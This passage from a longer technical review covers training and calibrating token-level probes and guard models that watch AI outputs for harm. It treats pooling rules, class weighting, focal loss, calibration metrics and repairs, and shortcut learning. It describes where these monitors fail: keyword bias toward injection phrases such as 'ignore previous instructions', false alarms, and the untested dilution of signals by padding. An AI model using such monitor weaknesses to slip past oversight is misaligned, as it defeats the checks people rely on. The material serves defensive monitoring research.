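McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's advice could have serious consequences. Combining token scores by attention, softmax weighting or the mean worked best. They attribute this to the judgement depending on the whole conversation. Taking the maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough to make the judgement.

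Even in short texts, averaging can worsen detection if it includes the prompt. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. Averaging over the response alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.932, but including the prompt lowered it to 0.853. Using the last token gave 0.952, and taking the maximum gave 0.885.

The rule for combining token scores matters less when training and test data are alike. Kramár and colleagues report median AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.983 for attention, MultiMax and rolling-means probes on standard classification datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Ordinary attention had the highest median, although it missed seven in eight of the long attacks on Gemini.

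The pooling rule matters most when the harmful part is a small share of the text and the texts in deployment are much longer than those in training. An agent session with one destructive call meets both conditions. For such a session, the maximum of rolling means seems the best starting point, with a window no longer than the call and the same rule in training and deployment. The threshold should be based on the highest scores reached in complete harmless sessions of similar length. For a response that is mostly weapons instructions, the mean of all token scores would probably be enough, unless the operator wants to stop the response before it is finished.

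## What weighting does to the monitor's probabilities

A threshold set on harmless sessions uses only the order of the monitor's scores, but other decisions depend on their actual values. A pharmacist may want to know whether nine in ten doses with a score of 0.9 are really wrong. An operator who weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm also needs accurate probabilities. A monitor is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 90% of the tokens it scores at 0.9 are harmful.

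Plain cross-entropy encourages this. Suppose many tokens look identical to the monitor, and a share $r$ of them is harmful. If the monitor gives them all the probability $p$, their average loss is

$$-r\ln p-(1-r)\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is $p-r$, so the loss is lowest only at $p=r$. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper. Only some of the weights described earlier move this minimum.

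### Undoing a class weight

A class weight of $w$ on harmful tokens multiplies the first term by $w$. The slope is then zero when $wr(1-p)=(1-r)p$, which gives

$$p=\frac{wr}{wr+1-r},\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}+\ln w .$$

The weight adds the same amount, $\ln w$, to every logit. Solving for $r$ recovers the true risk:

$$r=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)} .$$

The digoxin answer's weight of 499 adds 6.2 to each logit. A reported 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 0.2%, a reported 90% to 1.8%, and a reported 99% to 17%. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) considers a similar case with a weight of 99 and finds that the best prediction is high unless the true probability is very low. It contrasts this with training on unweighted data and applying the weights afterwards. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) derives a correction for weighted losses and shows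 that it is equivalent to older formulas for data with the wrong share of positives, including one by Elkan.

Medical statisticians have warned about this for some time. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) argues the point using logistic regression, the same model as a linear probe. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on predicting deaths after heart surgery, summarises earlier work on logistic regression in which such corrections did not improve AUROC and led to systematic overestimates of risk. A constant upward shift of the logits would produce both results.

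The inverse formula works only if $w$ is the same known number for every answer. If a developer computes TokenHD's weights separately for each answer, the ratio between the weights is 499 for the digoxin answer but 4 for an answer with a fifth of its tokens wrong, so no single shift can undo the weighting for both.

The formula also assumes that the weight had its full effect, but Byrd and Lipton found that this effect can fade in long training. If a weight of 499 has moved the logits by only 3, subtracting 6.2 makes every risk about 25 times too low. A developer should therefore check the shift on labelled data before relying on the formula.

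### Why a span weight does less damage

A weight that depends only on the input behaves differently. If every token that looks like this one gets the weight $v$, whatever its label, the average loss is

$$v\,\big[-r\ln p-(1-r)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

which is still lowest at $p=r$. The weight makes some errors more expensive than others, so it can change what a probe of limited capacity learns, but it doesn't change the ideal answer.

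The span weight of 10 used by Obeso and colleagues comes close to this, because it applies to fabricated and real entities alike. It isn't exact, since a probe that reads from left to right doesn't always know whether it is inside an entity. The word "Brown" might begin the name of a case or just describe a colour. Suppose half of such tokens begin a case name and a tenth of those cases are invented, so the true risk is 5%. All the harmful tokens have a weight of 10, but half of all the tokens are ordinary words with a weight of 1. The best probability under the weighted loss is

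$$\frac{10\times0.05}{10\times0.05+10\times0.45+1\times0.5}=9.1\%.$$

This error is small compared with the one a class weight causes. But if annotators mark only the fabricated entities, every weighted token is harmful, so the span weight becomes a class weight of 10.

### Focal loss pulls probabilities towards one half

Focal loss has no fixed weight to divide out, because its factor changes with the monitor's own prediction. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that it is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above 0. With two labels, one can see why by setting the slope of the average loss to zero:

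$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}\frac{p-\gamma(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{(1-p)-\gamma p\ln p}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this reduces to $p=r$. With $\gamma=2$ and $p=0.09$, the first factor is 0.0098 and the second is 0.195, so the odds are 0.0019. Only about 0.2% of the tokens that the monitor scores at 9% are therefore harmful.

| True risk | Cross-entropy | Class weight of 499 | Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ |
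|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 83% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 98% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.98% | 69% |

Focal loss pulls every probability towards one half, so it overstates small risks and understates large ones. Charoenphakdee and colleagues call this underconfidence, because the probability of the more likely label is always too low. When a monitor of rare harm is underconfident that a comma is harmless, it overstates the chance that the comma is harmful. They also prove that focal loss can produce overconfidence, but only with more than two labels. They found it with as few as five labels when $\gamma$ was very small, and more readily with 1,000. This could affect a detector that sorts errors into many types, but not a monitor with two labels.

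The distortion is worst for the safest tokens. When $\gamma=2$ and the risk is near zero, the true risk $r$ is roughly $3p^3$, where $p$ is the reported probability, so a thousandfold drop in risk lowers the reported probability only tenfold. The monitor gives a comma with a true risk of one in a million a probability of 0.7%. An operator who added up the probabilities in an answer of 2,000 such tokens would expect 14 errors instead of 0.002.

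An operator can recover the true odds by putting the reported $p$ into the right-hand side of the equation above, without any extra data or training. If the developer also gave harmful tokens a class weight, the operator has to divide the odds by that weight. Larger values of $p$ always give larger values of $r$, so the correction doesn't change how the tokens rank.

### Focal loss in overconfident networks

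The theory seems to conflict with experiments. Mukhoti and colleagues reported in 2020 that large image classifiers were better calibrated when trained with focal loss than with cross-entropy, and recommended $\gamma=3$.

The explanation is that large networks don't reach the ideal optimum. They fit their training labels almost perfectly, which leaves their probabilities on new data too close to 0 and 1. Focal loss moves probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the two errors can cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this by varying network size and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best-calibrated value of $\gamma$ was 0 for a network of 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. With a tenth of the data, the best value for the largest network rose to 3.

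For the same reason, their correction improved calibration on a larger set of photographed house numbers, where the networks had enough data, but worsened it with standard training on CIFAR-10. On 30 further datasets, uncorrected focal loss was usually worse calibrated than cross-entropy, and the correction made the two comparable.

In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) explain the same effect by splitting focal loss into two parts. They prove that training with it is equivalent to adding a fixed layer that makes the network's probabilities more extreme, and then training with a strictly proper loss. Developers use the probabilities from before that layer, which are too cautious on the training data and therefore closer to right on new data.

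The fixed layer is almost the same as multiplying each logit by a constant, which Komisarenko and Kull estimate at $0.95\gamma+0.85$. For $\gamma=2$, the constant is 2.75, which turns a reported 9% back into roughly 0.2%. They also combined the layer with ordinary temperature scaling, described below, and got better calibration on three image datasets than with temperature scaling alone.

A linear probe trained on millions of tokens is more like the 8-layer network, so its focal scores probably need the correction. A large text monitor that has seen its training data many times may not need it. Komisarenko and Kull don't address class imbalance, so their experiments don't show how well the two errors cancel when one token in 500 is harmful.

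### What a pooled score means

Even calibrated token scores don't determine the probability that an answer contains an error. If each of the 2,000 tokens in the digoxin answer has a 0.2% risk of error, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.998^{2000}$, or 98%, when the errors are independent, but only 0.2% when they always occur together. The answer's risk is at least the highest token probability and at most the sum of the token probabilities, and the gap between these limits is wide for long answers.

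A developer can avoid this by training on the pooled score. Cross-entropy on the highest logit in a text is still strictly proper for the whole text, so a flexible enough monitor would output the probability that the text is harmful, given the rate of harm in the training data. The other tokens' scores aren't meaningful as probabilities, because the loss only requires them to stay below the highest one. Similarly, the span-max loss gives one meaningful probability per entity.

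Some losses for finding the decisive tokens don't produce probabilities at all. Niu and colleagues' loss for HaMI is one of these. If right and wrong answers are equally common and an answer with risk $r$ gets the score $f$, its average loss is

$$r(1-f)+(1-r)f=r+(1-2r)f.$$

This is lowest at $f=1$ when $r$ is above one half and at $f=0$ when $r$ is below one half, so risks of 51% and 99% should both get a score of 1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a multiple-instance probe whose raw scores aren't probabilities either. It converts them with a logistic regression fitted on separate statements, using a new regression for each probe.

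The softmax-weighted loss is harder to interpret, because a token's weight depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a suspicious phrase appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges. In a harmless exchange it has the highest score and, at a low temperature, gets all the weight. In a harmful one, 19 other tokens score just as high, so it gets a twentieth of the weight. If training treats the weights as constants, this has the same effect as giving the harmful class a weight of 1/20, and the phrase's predicted probability of harm settles at 4.8% instead of 50%. It would settle higher if fewer tokens in the harmful exchange matched its score, so no fixed formula converts these scores to probabilities.

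This is partly intentional, because the loss is meant to let a harmless opening score near 0 whatever follows it. The score reflects only what has appeared so far, not how the exchange will end, so 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% risk.

The labels can also affect the scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on probabilities from a larger classifier instead of on labels of 0 and 1. A probe trained this way learns that classifier's average probability, including any overconfidence. In deployment, they replaced the 16-token average with a moving average, which takes less computation but changes the scores again.

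### How a useless monitor gets a perfect calibration score

Most papers summarise calibration with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). For two labels, one version sorts the $N$ items into bins by their stated probability of harm and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of items in a bin, $\bar y_b$ the share that is harmful and $\bar p_b$ their average stated probability. Another common version bins items by the probability of the likelier label and compares it with accuracy. ECE values below 0.05 usually count as good.

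On the digoxin answer, a monitor that assigns every token a 0.2% probability of being harmful has an ECE of 0, but it is useless because it doesn't separate harmful tokens from harmless ones. The ECE is 0 because all 2,000 tokens fall in one bin, where the average probability and the share of harmful tokens are both 0.2%.

An actively misleading monitor can have the same ECE. Suppose it gives a probability of 4.17% to each of the 96 correct digits and 0 to everything else, including the wrong dose. With ten equal-width bins, all the scores still fall in the lowest bin and average 0.002, so the ECE is 0. A third monitor might give 90% to 20 tokens, only four of them wrong, and 0 to the rest. Its alarms are right 20% of the time instead of 90%, but its ECE is only 0.007 because it flags just 20 of the 2,000 tokens.

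*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) faults ECE for depending on the scale of the probabilities, and notes that an unchanged model's ECE tends to fall as the test set grows. *TCE* (2023) compared calibration measures on severely imbalanced datasets. On one of them, several models had a small ECE even though a statistical test of their probabilities indicated that none was well calibrated. *Calibrate* (2022) made the majority class progressively larger and found that predictions for majority items stayed well calibrated while those for minority items became overconfident. An average over all items can hide this overconfidence.

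It is better to plot the part of the range where alarms occur. A reliability diagram plots the observed share of harmful items against the monitor's stated probability. For rare harm, both axes should be logarithmic, so that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally far apart. Each bin should contain a similar number of harmful items, because that number determines the precision of the point. Ten harmful items give a standard error of about 32% of the estimated risk, and 100 give about 10%. Neighbouring tokens from one error, such as the four tokens of the digoxin dose, should count as one example.

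Two numbers can accompany the plot. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) describes a check that fits a regression of the outcomes on the predictions and reports its intercept and slope. Using the logit $z$ as the predictor, the fitted line is

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=a+bz .$$

The intercept $a$ and slope $b$ help to identify the cause of the distortion.

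| Source of the scores | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Class weight of 499 | −6.2 | 1 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0 | about 2.7 |
| Overconfident network | varies | below 1 |

Average cross-entropy on test data is another useful measure. A monitor that always gives a probability of 0.2% has a loss of 0.014 on the digoxin answer, so a monitor worth using must have a lower loss than that. The monitor that gives the wrong dose a probability of 0 has an infinite loss.

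All of these checks compare the monitor with labels, which may be wrong. A monitor that perfectly predicted the labels of Obeso and colleagues' annotator, with the error rates given earlier, would report

$$0.806\,r+0.158\,(1-r),$$

so it would give a certainly correct citation a probability of 15.8%. A test set with the same annotator's labels would show this monitor as perfectly calibrated.

### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

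Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public test sets. Several gave most of their verdicts more than 90% confidence, which their accuracy didn't justify. A model that classified well could still give poorly calibrated probabilities. For example, on prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

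*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how probable a text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting the label. Its probabilities are more accurate than Qwen3Guard's, although Qwen3Guard ranks texts slightly better on average. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard for models that handle images and text. It scores a response in one pass, without writing out any reasoning.

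Calibration varies even more among probes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes on four small models to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on textbook-style questions, but their probabilities were much less reliable. For one model, the best threshold moved between 0.04 and 1.00 depending on the style of the question. In contrast, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports very good calibration for linear probes that detect machine-written text.

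| Monitor | Average ECE | ECE after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, on prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% (temperature) |
| MD-Judge, on responses | 11.4% | 14.5% (temperature) |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.8% | |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | |
| ResponseGuard | 4.3% | 1.5% (temperature) |
| Linear probes, medical answers | 34.1% | 13.5% (Platt) |
| Linear probes, machine-written text | 1.0% or less | |

These figures come from different test sets, so the rows can't be ranked fairly. The medical test sets were half correct and half incorrect by design, and harmful items are far more common in most safety benchmarks than in live traffic. A low ECE here is weak evidence that a monitor will be well calibrated when only one token in 500 is positive.

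A likely reason for the poor medical result is the small training set, 800 statements based on 400 exam questions. A linear probe can normally separate so few examples, so its logits grow too large. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that when a linear classifier separates its training data, its predicted probabilities become more inflated as one class becomes rarer. A probe trained on ten harmful texts can therefore be badly calibrated even without weighting.

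### Repairs and the examples they need

The easiest repair is prior correction, which shifts every logit by a known amount. It undoes a class weight and adjusts for a different rate of harm in deployment. For example, LLaDA-Guard's probabilities are based on half of all texts being unsafe. If only one in 10,000 is, the correction subtracts 9.2 from each logit, which lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.0009.

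Prior correction requires no labelled examples if the weight and the rate of harm are known. But it assumes that harmful texts differ between training and deployment only in how often they occur. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on classifiers trained with SMOTE, a method that creates rare examples by interpolating between real ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.090 to 0.096, so the correction didn't help. Developers who train monitors on attacks written by language models risk the same failure, since those attacks may differ from real ones in more than frequency.

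Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$, chosen to minimise the loss on separate labelled data. It suits overconfident networks, which need $T$ above 1, and networks trained with focal loss, which need $T$ below 1. It can't undo a class weight. With a weight of 499, an average token has a logit of 0, and dividing 0 by $T$ leaves the probability at 50%. *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) describes a case where temperature scaling made the rare class's probabilities worse. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others. On responses, this lowered the average error for most guards but raised it for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them.

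Platt scaling fits both a shift and a slope, using the regression line given above, so it can correct for a class weight and overconfidence together. Isotonic regression instead fits a rising step function, which can correct distortions of almost any shape but needs much more data. Mishra and colleagues fitted each method on about 100 statements. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of their 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE above 0.05.

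The standard error of each method's estimate gives a rough idea of how many harmful examples the method needs. When harmless examples are plentiful, the standard error of a shift is about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ independent harmful examples. Ten examples leave the corrected odds uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, and 100 leave them uncertain by about 10%. The standard error of a slope is about $1/(s\sqrt n)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logits of harmful items. If $s$ is 2, ten examples leave the slope uncertain by about 0.16, which is an uncertainty of about one logit at a logit of −6.

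| Repair | What it fits | Independent harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | nothing, if weight and rate of harm are known | none |
| Temperature scaling | one slope | a few dozen |
| Platt scaling | a shift and a slope | about 100 |
| Isotonic regression | a separate level for each score range | several hundred or more |

With too few examples, isotonic regression can also produce dangerously overconfident probabilities. It assigns a probability of exactly 0 to every text that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful example in the calibration data. If those data contain only four harmful texts, there is very little evidence for a probability of 0.

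A developer who can't find 100 harmful examples in live traffic can collect them separately and combine them with a sample of harmless traffic. If the sample keeps one in every 1,000 harmless texts, Platt scaling gives the right slope but a shift that is too high by $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9, which the developer can subtract. As with SMOTE, this works only if the collected examples resemble the harmful texts in live traffic.

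Two other methods do not require a labelled calibration set. Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, measures the guard's bias on a blank input and corrects its verdicts accordingly. For Llama Guard 2, this lowered the average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised it on responses from 23.2% to 30.2%. *UniGuard* (2026) calibrates the guard during training. It presents each case in several formats, estimates how reliably the guard identifies the correct label across them, and pulls the guard's confidence towards that estimate. By default, it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a person can review an uncertain case.

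### Thresholds that need only an order

Many monitors don't need any of these repairs. If the threshold is the score that 0.1% of harmless exchanges exceed, adding 6.2 to every logit raises the threshold by 6.2 too, and the same exchanges trigger an alarm. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope, and the focal correction also leave the alarms unchanged, because none of them changes the order of the scores.

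This also applies to a maximum over tokens, but not to an average of token probabilities. Suppose one text has one token with a risk of 90% and nine with a risk of 0.01%, while another has ten tokens with a risk of 5%. The first text has the higher average, at 9% to 5%. A class weight of 499 changes the averages to 14% and 96%, which reverses the order. Averaging the logits avoids this because a constant shift moves both averages equally.

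Setting such a threshold requires many harmless examples but no harmful ones. If the threshold is set so that 0.1% of harmless exchanges exceed it, only ten in a sample of 10,000 will do so, and the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. With 100,000 exchanges, the uncertainty drops to about a tenth of the rate.

The rate also holds only for traffic similar to the data used to set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of an earlier classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, but it refused 0.038% of production traffic. With thresholds set for 5% of harmless validation sessions, the Iris probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

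They also found that harmless requests and harmless agent actions had different score distributions, so they set a separate threshold for each, then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the share of flagged sessions was right. A single threshold would have produced most of its false alarms on whichever type scored higher.

Ranking outputs by score is useful only if the scores differ. Na examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there was almost nowhere to set a threshold between the scores. Isotonic regression can cause a milder version of this problem, since each step gives many different scores the same value.

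### Decisions that need comparable scores

Elkan's threshold rule, estimates of how many harmful answers got through, and sending uncertain cases to a person all depend on calibrated probabilities. Na found that when ResponseGuard handed off the least certain half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The same rule would fail with a class weight of 499. A monitor that sent every token scored between 0.3 and 0.7 for review would pick tokens with true risks between 0.09% and 0.47%. It would not send a token with a true risk of 50%, because it would score that token as almost certainly harmful.

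Combining monitors requires something weaker than full calibration. In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, the final score of an exchange that reaches the second classifier is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

A class weight $w$ in the probe's training would do no harm here, because it would add $0.55\ln w$ to every final score and the final threshold could move by the same amount. The scale of the probe's logits matters much more. If overfitting doubled them, the mix would behave like 71% probe and 29% classifier. If focal loss with $\gamma=2$ shrank them by a factor of 2.7, the probe's effective share would be 31%.

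For each pair of monitors, Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight that let the fewest attacks through. This weight compensates for any fixed difference in scale between the monitors, so neither had to be calibrated. Equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tuned the weights on the test set, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new attacks.

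The weights are specific to one pair of monitors. If a developer retrains the probe for longer, changes its loss or moves it to a new model, its logits may have a different scale, and the old weight of 0.55 would then no longer give it the same influence. Platt scaling both monitors before mixing makes the weights easier to reuse.

The mixed score isn't a probability even when both inputs are. Suppose half of all exchanges are harmful, and two calibrated monitors whose errors are independent within each class both report 90%. The correct combined probability is 98.8%, which comes from adding their logits, but the weighted average is still 90%. Real monitors share some mistakes, so the correct probability is somewhere between the two, and an operator has to calibrate the mixed score on labelled exchanges to get it.

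## Monitors that learn the keyword instead of the harm

A monitor can rank its test texts well and give accurate probabilities for them while relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the text harmful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that once a model learns a shortcut, its decisions may depend on it entirely, even if it is only an accident of the dataset.

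Each running example has an obvious shortcut. A monitor trained on wrong doses might flag any numeral, one trained on invented precedents might flag any unusual case name, and one trained on destructive agent calls might flag any call named "delete". *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) lists tool names, session length and tags left by the evaluation software as features that could give away the label. In a public sample from LinuxArena, an agent-safety evaluation, simple word and length features separated honest sessions from attacks. A guard could use these features as a shortcut, but this result doesn't prove that any guard does.

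### Why concentrating the loss raises the risk

The losses in the earlier sections all make the monitor's learning depend on a few tokens, so it can learn whatever those tokens happen to share instead of the harm. If a developer's ten wrong answers are all about digoxin, the monitor can get a low loss by learning the drug's name. A class weight of 499 increases the ten answers' effect on the loss but doesn't add examples about other drugs.

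Models also tend to learn simple features first. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, suggests that words like "exploit" can lower the loss early and leave little gradient for learning harmful intent. The paper offers this as an intuition, but the slope of cross-entropy supports it. If a keyword alone brings a harmful text's predicted probability of being harmful to 0.95, the slope with respect to the logit has a magnitude of only 0.05, so the gradient from that text for any other feature is a twentieth of its largest possible size.

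Losses that act on the highest-scoring token also reinforce whichever token is already ahead. Suppose a developer has 100 answers with a wrong digoxin dose and 1,000 harmless answers, and applies cross-entropy to each answer's highest-scoring token. Early in training, the word "digoxin" has a logit of 0.5 and the wrong dose has a logit of 0.4. In the answers with the wrong dose, the loss therefore raises the logit of "digoxin" and gives the dose no gradient.

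The same loss pushes the word's score back down in harmless answers that mention digoxin. If the monitor uses only that word, the score settles at the fraction of answers mentioning digoxin that are wrong, so it depends on how many harmless ones the developer supplies.

| Harmless answers that mention digoxin | Probability where "digoxin" settles | Logit | Share of the loss the word removes |
|---|---|---|---|
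| 5 | 95% | 3.0 | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 59% |
| 900 | 10% | −2.2 | 3% |

The last column compares the keyword monitor with one that gives every answer the same probability. With five harmless digoxin answers, the word's logit settles far above the dose's logit of 0.4, so the dose never becomes the highest-scoring token and the monitor never learns about it. With 100 harmless answers, the word's logit falls towards 0, the dose overtakes it in the wrong answers, and training starts to raise the dose's logit.

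These harmless digoxin answers are hard negatives. Training on 1,000 harmless answers can teach the monitor to detect either the keyword or the harm, depending on how many of them are hard negatives.

### Probes and guards that react to surface features

Real monitors readily learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so the task required little understanding of the prompts.

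GPT-4o then replaced the harmful words in the malicious prompts and kept the rest of each sentence, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Accuracy on these harmless requests was between 8% and 37%, so the probes still flagged most of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. In this case the probes' main shortcut was the form of the sentence rather than the harmful word.

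A likely cause is that the harmless training prompts came from general instruction sets, which probably contain few requests phrased like the attacks. The results are therefore better evidence about training without hard negatives than about what a probe can learn. Wang and colleagues also found false positive rates of 40–80% on the harmless part of XSTest, a set of prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Better-trained text monitors do much better on these prompts. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4% of them.

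Probes sometimes react to words a person wouldn't guess. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) lists the highest-scoring tokens of its harm probes. Many are plausible, but the lists also include "say", "top" and "stopped".

Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in text a model reads. Many begin by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, which makes "ignore" a very recognisable keyword. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) wrote 339 harmless texts containing trigger words like "ignore" and tested injection monitors on them. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of these texts but also 73% of ordinary harmless ones, so its problem went well beyond keywords. ProtectAIv2 showed keyword bias more clearly, flagging 43% of the texts with trigger words and 14% of the ordinary ones.

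Lek and colleagues found that recent guards flagged the same texts much less often. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the texts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. These are general safety guards, so their lower rates are not evidence that injection detectors have improved by that much. Llama Guard 3, an older general guard, flagged only 0.3% in Li and Liu's test, but it also caught only 28% of real injections.

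Training against one shortcut can leave a narrower one in place. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 61 harmless samples to test language models trained to resist prompt injections. Models trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of the samples that contained trigger words, including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Another method, SecAlign, included harmless security documents marked as safe in its training data. Its models refused at most 7% of everyday texts with trigger words, but 45–65% of texts that combined a trigger word with security terms. They had apparently learned to react to that combination instead of to the trigger word alone.

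### He and colleagues' top-8 loss

He and colleagues argue that hard negatives can't solve the problem alone. Cunningham and colleagues had already trained their probes on plenty of harmless scientific text, yet the probes still raised false alarms on technical terms. He and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the probe's output.

Their probes look for help with biological and chemical weapons, and each training exchange has one label. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they average the token logits over sliding windows of 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$. But instead of weighting every window by a softmax, they average the eight highest windows and apply cross-entropy to the result:

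$$z_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\in\text{top 8}}\bar z_t .$$

In harmless exchanges, they add a penalty of 0.01 times the weighted variance of the window scores,

$$V=\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean under the same weights. A harmless text in which one term sends the score far above its surroundings has a high variance. Harmful exchanges are exempt because their evidence may really come in separate bursts, such as a request and a later elaboration.

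On biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 35.55% higher than with the softmax-weighted loss, a relative gain that would take recall from 60% to 81%, for example. AUROC rose only from 97.40 to 98.21, because most of the improvement was at low false positive rates. For the ablation, He and colleagues therefore use a log-space AUROC, which plots the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The table shows the results for Llama on a scale of 0 to 100, with standard deviations for chemistry.

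| Training loss | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over windows | 78.93 ± 1.06 | 65.35 |
| Softmax with variance penalty | 79.30 ± 1.41 | 68.99 |
| Top 8 windows | 80.96 ± 2.83 | 78.83 |
| Top 8 windows with variance penalty | 81.68 ± 2.56 | 82.15 |

On Llama, the 2.75-point gain in chemistry is weak evidence because it is about as large as the spread between runs. The evidence is stronger on Qwen3 8B, where the score rose from 73.45 to 76.22 with a spread of at most one point. Applying the variance penalty to harmful exchanges as well removed its benefit on Llama. In chemistry, the choice of activations mattered more than the training loss. Llama's score was 12 points higher when the probe read the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream, the running total that most probes use.

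The biology gain is much larger, and most of it comes from the harder of two test sets. The easier set contrasts jailbreaks with ordinary chats, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting biology terms. In the harder set, harmful and harmless conversations are both about biology. On Qwen3, the reported averages imply that the new loss raised the score from about 35 to 67 on the harder set and from 87 to 94 on the easier one. We would expect this pattern if the old probe had relied on vocabulary.

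The chemistry tests are less clear. If the new loss mainly corrected a reliance on keywords, it should help most on harmless chats about chemistry. On Llama, it added 4.1 points on those chats and 3.9 on chats about other topics. On Gemma 2, the gains were 4.4 and 0.5, which fits the keyword explanation better, although the score on other chats was already high.

He and colleagues also tested the keyword problem directly. They combined 64 alarming biology terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and questions about a word's origin, and kept 448 prompts that another model rated clearly innocent. AUROC fell for every probe and for a fine-tuned language model. The new loss beat the softmax-weighted one by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, but another probe did better than both on each model.

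Most probes still flagged players asking how to progress in Plague Inc., a game about spreading a virus. He and colleagues say long professional conversations full of technical terms are also an unsolved case, because they can look like sustained planning. They didn't test attackers who know about the probe and pad their requests with harmless text to dilute the signal.

### Whether the loss needs several pieces of evidence

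He and colleagues want several windows to support each alarm, but the windows overlap, so one extreme token can account for all eight. The table shows the effect for runs of tokens with a logit of 8 in a text where every other token has a logit of −2. The last column uses eight windows that may not overlap, which would require separate evidence.

| High-scoring run | Highest window | Top 8 windows | 8 separate windows |
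|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 tokens (wrong dose) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| 16 tokens | 8.0 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| 20 tokens (destructive call) | 8.0 | 7.7 | −0.4 |

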